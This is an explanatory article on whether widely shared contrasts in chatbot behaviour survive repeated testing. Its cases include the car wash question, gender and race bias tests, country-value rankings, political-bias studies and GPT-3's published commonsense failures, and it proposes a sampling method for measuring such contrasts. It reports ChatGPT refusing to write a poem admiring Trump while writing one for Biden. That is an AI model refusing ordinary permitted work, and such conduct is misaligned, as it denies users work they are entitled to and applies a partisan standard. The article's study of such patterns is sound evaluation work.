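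Leaving out the distance may make the question much easier. Opper's *我要洗车,是开车去,还是走路去?* asks in Chinese whether to drive or walk to get a car washed, without giving the distance. All seven models answered "drive", including GPT-5.4 and Sonar Pro, which had both chosen walking when the distance was 50 metres. The language changed too, so the poll can't establish that omitting the distance made the difference. But Li and colleagues found that hiding the distance moved all seven of their models towards driving.

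Another version of the question deliberately relies on single tries. For *The Carwash Test*, the tester typed "My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away" into a fresh chat, asked whether to walk or drive, and recorded the first answer. The test ran on many systems between March and May 2026. In an update, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks reports that most models still fail.

The methodology page defends the single try by pointing out that most automated products use only a model's first response. This is a good reason not to ask "are you sure?", but it doesn't justify stopping after one chat. Such a product depends on how often first responses are right, and a tester needs many first responses to estimate that.

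### From one question to a kind of task

The car wash question interests people mainly because they think it shows how well a model notices unstated requirements. Li and colleagues tested this more broadly by running 14 models ten times on each of 142 everyday questions with a hidden requirement. The models averaged 84% overall, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.

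On that last group of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0%. In Opper's ten tries at the car wash question, they had scored 100% and 0%. Opus 4.6 still did better on the similar questions, but the gap shrank from 100 points to about 21. Anyone who judged Sonnet 4.5 by the car wash question alone would have thought it far worse at this kind of problem than it was.

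A correct "drive" can also give a model too much credit. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine, and a model that still says "drive" may lean towards that answer in general. This seems true of GPT-OSS-120B. It favoured walking only weakly even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it answer "drive" for the car wash.

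Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions and tested ten models on them. The two questions in each pair differed by only a few words, but the hidden requirement applied in only one. Claude Opus 4.6 met the requirement practically every time it applied, the best result of the ten. But it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the tries where it didn't, compared with 10% for human raters. On both kinds of question combined, it ranked fourth.

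Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used the question only as an illustration and didn't rerun it. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise and distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The team chose requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

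The results are still useful for comparing models. In Opper's 49-vote poll, Opus 4.7's answer was drive and GPT-5.5's was walk, and Opus also did better overall on Wu and colleagues' test. But GPT-5.5 led by 52.8% to 30.3% on requests where a tool, such as the slotted spoon, lacked a property it needed, so the car wash vote would have been a poor guide to which model handles those requests better.

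### Whether newer models have learned the answer

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, said that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results partly support him. Grok-4-1 scored 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 out of 10 without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro also scored zero, and the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got a perfect score.

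His colleague Marina Danilevsky saw the question mainly as a test of whether a model can work out what a user wants. She also said that people could no longer reproduce the failure at home, because the example was on Reddit and "It's been learned". That was too sweeping, since GPT-5.5 came out two months after the question went viral and still answered that the user should walk in Opper's poll, as did most of the other models.

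Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro, correctly answered that the person should drive and explained that the car had to be at the car wash, but each had only one try. None of these tests included GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

A newer model that answers "drive" may have been trained on the car wash question, so a less famous question with the same structure is a better test. Li and colleagues included one about getting new tyres fitted at a shop across the street. In July 2026, the ten models they tested answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

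## Other widely shared contrasts that were tested again

People have also re-tested at least seven other well-known claims about how language models behave. Five date from before 2025 and concern models that OpenAI has since replaced. For today's chatbots, those five are only of historical interest, but a contrast can still hold up or disappear for the same reasons.

### Contrasts that survived repetition

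Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 separately whether it would be acceptable to harass a woman, harass a man or sacrifice one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each question 50 times, each time in a new chat, and GPT-4 answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Every answer about harassing a woman was 1, while the answers averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person.

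Luck can't explain a gap that large over 50 tries, but the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 treated all violence against men as more acceptable. In a follow-up with 20 tries per question, GPT-4 strongly rejected abusing a woman whenever it answered, while its ratings for abusing a man averaged 4.2. For torture, the victim's sex made little difference. The bias also disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank the harms directly.

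In *ChatGPT, Gender Bias, and the Nuclear Apocalypse*, Johannes C. asked the newer GPT-4o each of the same questions once. It answered 1 for both harassing a woman and harassing a man, showing no gap. A single try on GPT-4 might also have shown no gap, because its ratings for a man had varied so widely that as many as a third of them could have been 1. GPT-4o rated abusing a man higher than abusing a woman, by 3 to 1. Johannes C. acknowledged that the sample was too small for any firm conclusion.

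A contrast about race also held up when the test was repeated, though its meaning is less clear. In Scientific American's *Even ChatGPT Says ChatGPT Is Racially Biased*, the psychologist Craig Piers asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for a brief story using the words "black, crime, knife, police". He asked for another with "white" in place of "black". ChatGPT then rated how threatening each story was, giving the first 4 out of 5 and the second 2.

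Piers repeated the exercise six times. The "black" stories averaged 3.8 and never scored below 3, while the "white" stories averaged 2.6 and never scored above 3. All the "black" stories took place in a city with "blackened" surroundings, and all the "white" ones in peaceful suburbs. If the words had no effect, six city stories and six suburban ones would divide this completely only once in 462 times. Five of the six "black" stories included a physical fight, compared with one of the six "white" stories, but this is weaker evidence because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Piers also picked out these details after reading the stories, which makes a chance difference easier to find.

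Repeating the prompts can't show why the stories differed. Piers saw strong circumstantial evidence of racial bias, but black and white are also colours, and the stories he printed used them for alleyways, leather jackets and snow. Running the prompt with "dark" and "pale", or describing the characters' race explicitly, would help separate the two explanations. The prompts he printed also listed "crime" and "knife" in a different order, which probably didn't matter much, but repetition would not have removed that difference.

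### Contrasts that depended on the answer format

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Their prompts made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another. The result turned out to depend on whether the model could express no preference.

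In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries three times in each order, which gave 330 answers for each answer format. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found.

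The original result reappeared under similar conditions, so the dispute is about what it means. Khan and colleagues argue that forced choices largely create the preferences they seem to reveal, which may slightly overstate the case. Every pair appeared in both orders, so GPT-4o's forced choices should have roughly evened out if it had no leaning. Even a slight leaning could affect a program that makes a model choose without offering a neutral option. But a leaning that disappears whenever the model can choose "No preference" is poor evidence for the "deeply ingrained biases" that Mazeika and colleagues described.

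The answer format also affected how models answered ordinary survey questions. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions about social and political attitudes, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the shifts.

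#### One hundred rounds of the same flawed prompt

In 2023, a paper reported that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States. According to its abstract, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers asked the same questions 100 times and shuffled them each time because they were concerned about randomness. This was a sensible precaution against chance results, but every round used the same kind of prompt.

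The prompt listed dozens of statements and told the model to choose how strongly it agreed with each one, then give an average Democrat's answer, then an average Republican's. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that when Colin Fraser put the Republican first, the model's own answers mostly agreed with the Republican's. Shuffling the statements couldn't have revealed this, since the Democrat still came first every time.

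Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the paper used text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't run on. When they put the paper's 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 outright. GPT-3.5 declined 33 and answered 24. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both models gave a direct response about 80% of the time. These results don't show that ChatGPT was politically neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it was. But the paper's method couldn't settle the question, even with more repetitions.

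Other tests from that spring show that a forced answer can easily look like a political opinion. Brookings' *The politics of AI* gave ChatGPT a series of statements and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". It replied "Not support" both to a statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to one that it would be bad policy. Anyone who tried only one of these statements could have posted the reply as proof of ChatGPT's opinion.

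#### A political test of recent models

The most recent of the seven claims concerns political bias. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*, Schaul (2026) asked six models 30 political questions. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Schaul also asked each question five times and the results stayed fairly stable, so sampling randomness was not the main weakness. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

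The test's unusual instructions limited each answer to 30 words, asked for writing at a 9th-grade level (for readers of about 14) and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that removed these conditions in stages. The table shows how often two of the models gave only left-leaning arguments.

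| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Same, without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's figures did reappear under its instructions. OpenAI may have failed to replicate them because it tested the model without those instructions, though it didn't explain in its statement how it ran the test. A 30-word limit would plausibly lead to one-sided answers. The line about the essay may also have mattered, since essays often argue for one side, but its apparent effect was within the margin of error.

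The last row is harder to compare with the others because the rerun dropped questions instead of changing the prompt. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of the dropped questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The filter is a reasonable way to define a live political debate, but the resulting success rate is for a different set of questions.

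GPT-5.5 gave more one-sided answers than Claude in every row, so the contrast between the two models held up much better than the percentages did. The gap in the last row is less certain than the 95 answers per model suggest. Those were presumably five tries at each of 19 questions, so GPT-5.5's 15 one-sided answers could all have come from three questions. But a stricter grading of the same answers also found a gap, with at least some preference for left-leaning arguments in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Two other language models did the grading, and one of them had matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases.

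ChatGPT's answers were more one-sided than Claude's, as the Post's story suggested, at least for these versions. But the story's 80% figure would have badly misled readers who took it as the share of political questions to which ChatGPT gives one-sided answers in ordinary use. Neither test included GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

### Failures found on one system and retried on another

The best-known collection of chatbot failures from August 2020 shows how several causes can mix. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published six mistakes by GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, the prompt described someone who poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drank it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

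Marcus and Davis also put their full results online. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The list includes about 80 distinct examples, according to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022). They ran most examples once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7.

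At least two of the six prompts published as failures had succeeded at the other temperature setting, but readers of the article alone couldn't have known which failures were consistent. GPT-3 continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette sensibly at temperature 0, but at 0.7 it moved on to the founding of a cremation association. Asked how to get a wide table through a doorway, it suggested sawing the door in half at temperature 0 and taking the table apart at 0.7. It failed on the grape juice story at both settings, and failed again after Marcus and Davis corrected a missing word in the prompt.

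Before running these tests, Marcus and Davis had tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and had kept only those it got wrong. The writer Gwern Branwen objects in *GPT-3* that GPT-3 itself then solved half of them. (By Marcus and Davis's count it was 45% of the tests, which included some near-duplicates.)

Part of that change was probably due to chance. But AI Dungeon also differed from GPT-3 in ways its users couldn't see. According to Branwen, the game used a model with extra training on adventure stories, changed the token probabilities and altered the prompt. The first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. With so many differences, nobody can tell how many of the failures were due to chance, hidden context or a different model.

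Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless" because they chose prompts they expected to be hard. Their main objection to GPT-3, which doesn't depend on those totals, is that users can't know in advance which wording will work. They note that a longer prompt with multiple-choice options got the right answer about the grape juice. Reruns that find a mixture of successes and failures would support their objection, but would also count against anyone who used a single failure to argue that GPT-3 could never answer such a question.

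Later models passed many of the old tests. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's earlier examples of GPT-2 failures well. In 2022, for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in Marcus's tests, word for word. It got four of the six published GPT-3 failures "unambiguously right", according to the page *GPT-3* in an archive of the blog. These results concern different models, so they don't show that the original reports were wrong.

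### Telling chance from an update

One political contrast from 2023 disappeared within a few months. Users noticed that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. Henry Brechter, an editor at the media company AllSides, opened a new account on 31 January 2023 and immediately asked for both poems. AllSides' *Biased AI* reports that ChatGPT praised Biden but declined to praise Trump because of his association with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". The fact-checking site Snopes also confirmed the contrast.

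Brookings found the same thing in mid-April with a plainer request for a poem about each president. By early May, ChatGPT would write one about Trump as well.

ChatGPT may always have refused only some of the time, or OpenAI may have changed something between April and May. If each pair of requests had shown the contrast half the time, there would have been a one in eight chance of AllSides, Snopes and Brookings all finding it. That makes a change more likely, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a site that failed to reproduce the contrast might not have published anything. Brookings also doesn't state how many times it asked in April or May.

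Counts from both dates would have made the answer much clearer. Suppose Brookings had asked for the Trump poem four times in April and got four refusals, then asked four times in May and got four poems. If the refusal rate had stayed the same, a set of four refusals and four poems would have only a 1 in 35 chance of having all the refusals on one date and all the poems on the other. With ten refusals and ten poems from ten requests on each date, the chance would be about 1 in 92,000.

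A tester who has only an old screenshot can still repeat the prompt. If the old answer turns up in some of the new tries, chance is enough to explain why it didn't appear in the others. If it never turns up, the model may have changed, or the answer may always have been rare.

Chance can also create an apparent difference between two models on the same day. In Brookings' tests, GPT-3.5 consistently supported the statement that prosecutors should prosecute people for low-level offences such as shoplifting, while GPT-4 supported it only some of the time. Brookings gave each statement in its tables three times and got the same reply every time, but three tries are too few to rule out similar variation in those replies.

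The best way to check for an update is to run the old and new versions side by side. Developers can often request a dated version of a model. Khan and colleagues, for example, used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 20241022, for 22 October 2024. If the old version still gives the old answer and the new one doesn't, the model has changed. This comparison can't detect a change in a chat app's system prompt, and it stops working once the company withdraws the old version.

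Answers that suddenly become uniform are another sign of a change. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 about a correlation involving Trump's tweets. The model had earlier given various, mostly absurd explanations, but later it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason. Luck is unlikely to explain this switch, but a new model or a lower temperature could.

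Once a tester has established that something changed, they can try similar but less famous prompts to see how far the change went. Alexander tried a comparable question alongside each of Marcus's, in case OpenAI had added the published examples to the model, and found no sign that it had. In the poem case, a tester could have asked about other divisive politicians. If ChatGPT still refused to write about most of them, OpenAI had probably fixed little beyond the publicised example.

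Some political patterns persist as companies update their models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes a later test in which seven chatbots took political quizzes. In that test, all but Grok had changed little in response to Washington's shifting politics.

### How often contrasts vanish

Nobody knows how often widely shared contrasts disappear when they are tested again, because no study seems to have rerun a representative set of them. The seven claims can only be grouped by what happened when they were retested.

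| Outcome or main cause | Claims | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change when repeated | Harassment ratings; crime stories | 2 |
| Wording or answer format | Value of lives; ChatGPT favouring Democrats; ChatGPT's one-sided political answers | 3 |
| A changed model | No poem for Trump | 1 |
| A mixture of chance, settings, hidden context and newer models | GPT-3's published failures | 1 |

No claim in the table clearly failed because of chance alone. In six of the seven cases, repeating roughly the same procedure on the same model reproduced the original result. In the seventh, some of GPT-3's failures became successes when only the sampling settings changed. Most problems appeared later, when someone changed the answer format or asked what the result meant.

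Six of these seven contrasts survived repetition, but they can't show how often viral contrasts do in general. Piers, Fulgu and Capraro, and Schaul all repeated their own tests, and they might never have published if the effect had disappeared. Outsiders tend to re-test claims that are famous or politically charged, or that they already doubt. They may also be more willing to publish a rerun that overturns a claim than one that confirms it. These biases push in different directions, and seven cases are too few to show which is stronger.

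The single tries on the car wash question are closer to a proper sample because Opper repeated the prompt on every model it had tested. 76% of the contrasts held up, but that figure applies to only one question, on which most models nearly always gave the same answer.

To measure the rate, researchers would need to choose their examples before anyone knew how the reruns would turn out. They could collect every post on a few platforms during one month that reported a contrast and passed a set number of views, then draw 100 at random. Posts that didn't give the exact prompt or the model would have to stay in the sample, counted as untestable. If the researchers replaced them with better-documented posts, the results would apply only to posts by careful testers.

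The reruns would have to start within a day or two, before the companies had time to change their models. For each post, the researchers could send both models the exact prompt 20 times and 20 paraphrases once each. They would fix the grading rules in advance, and the graders wouldn't know which model had written an answer. This would take 8,000 answers and would estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of contrasts that held up.

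That share would be too low if the researchers counted only statistically significant results. With 20 tries per model, a real gap between success rates of 80% and 60% would reach significance less than 30% of the time, so many real differences would appear to have vanished. The researchers should also report the average gap across the reruns, including those in which the other model did better. If that average were 30 percentage points, the model that did better in a viral post would, on average, be 30 points more likely to succeed on the next try.

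The researchers could run the same prompts again a month later, on both the original dated versions and the versions the apps were using by then, to see how many contrasts disappeared because of updates. They could also rerun a random set of contrasts that had attracted no attention. If those held up more often than the viral ones, popularity would be a reason to trust a contrast less.
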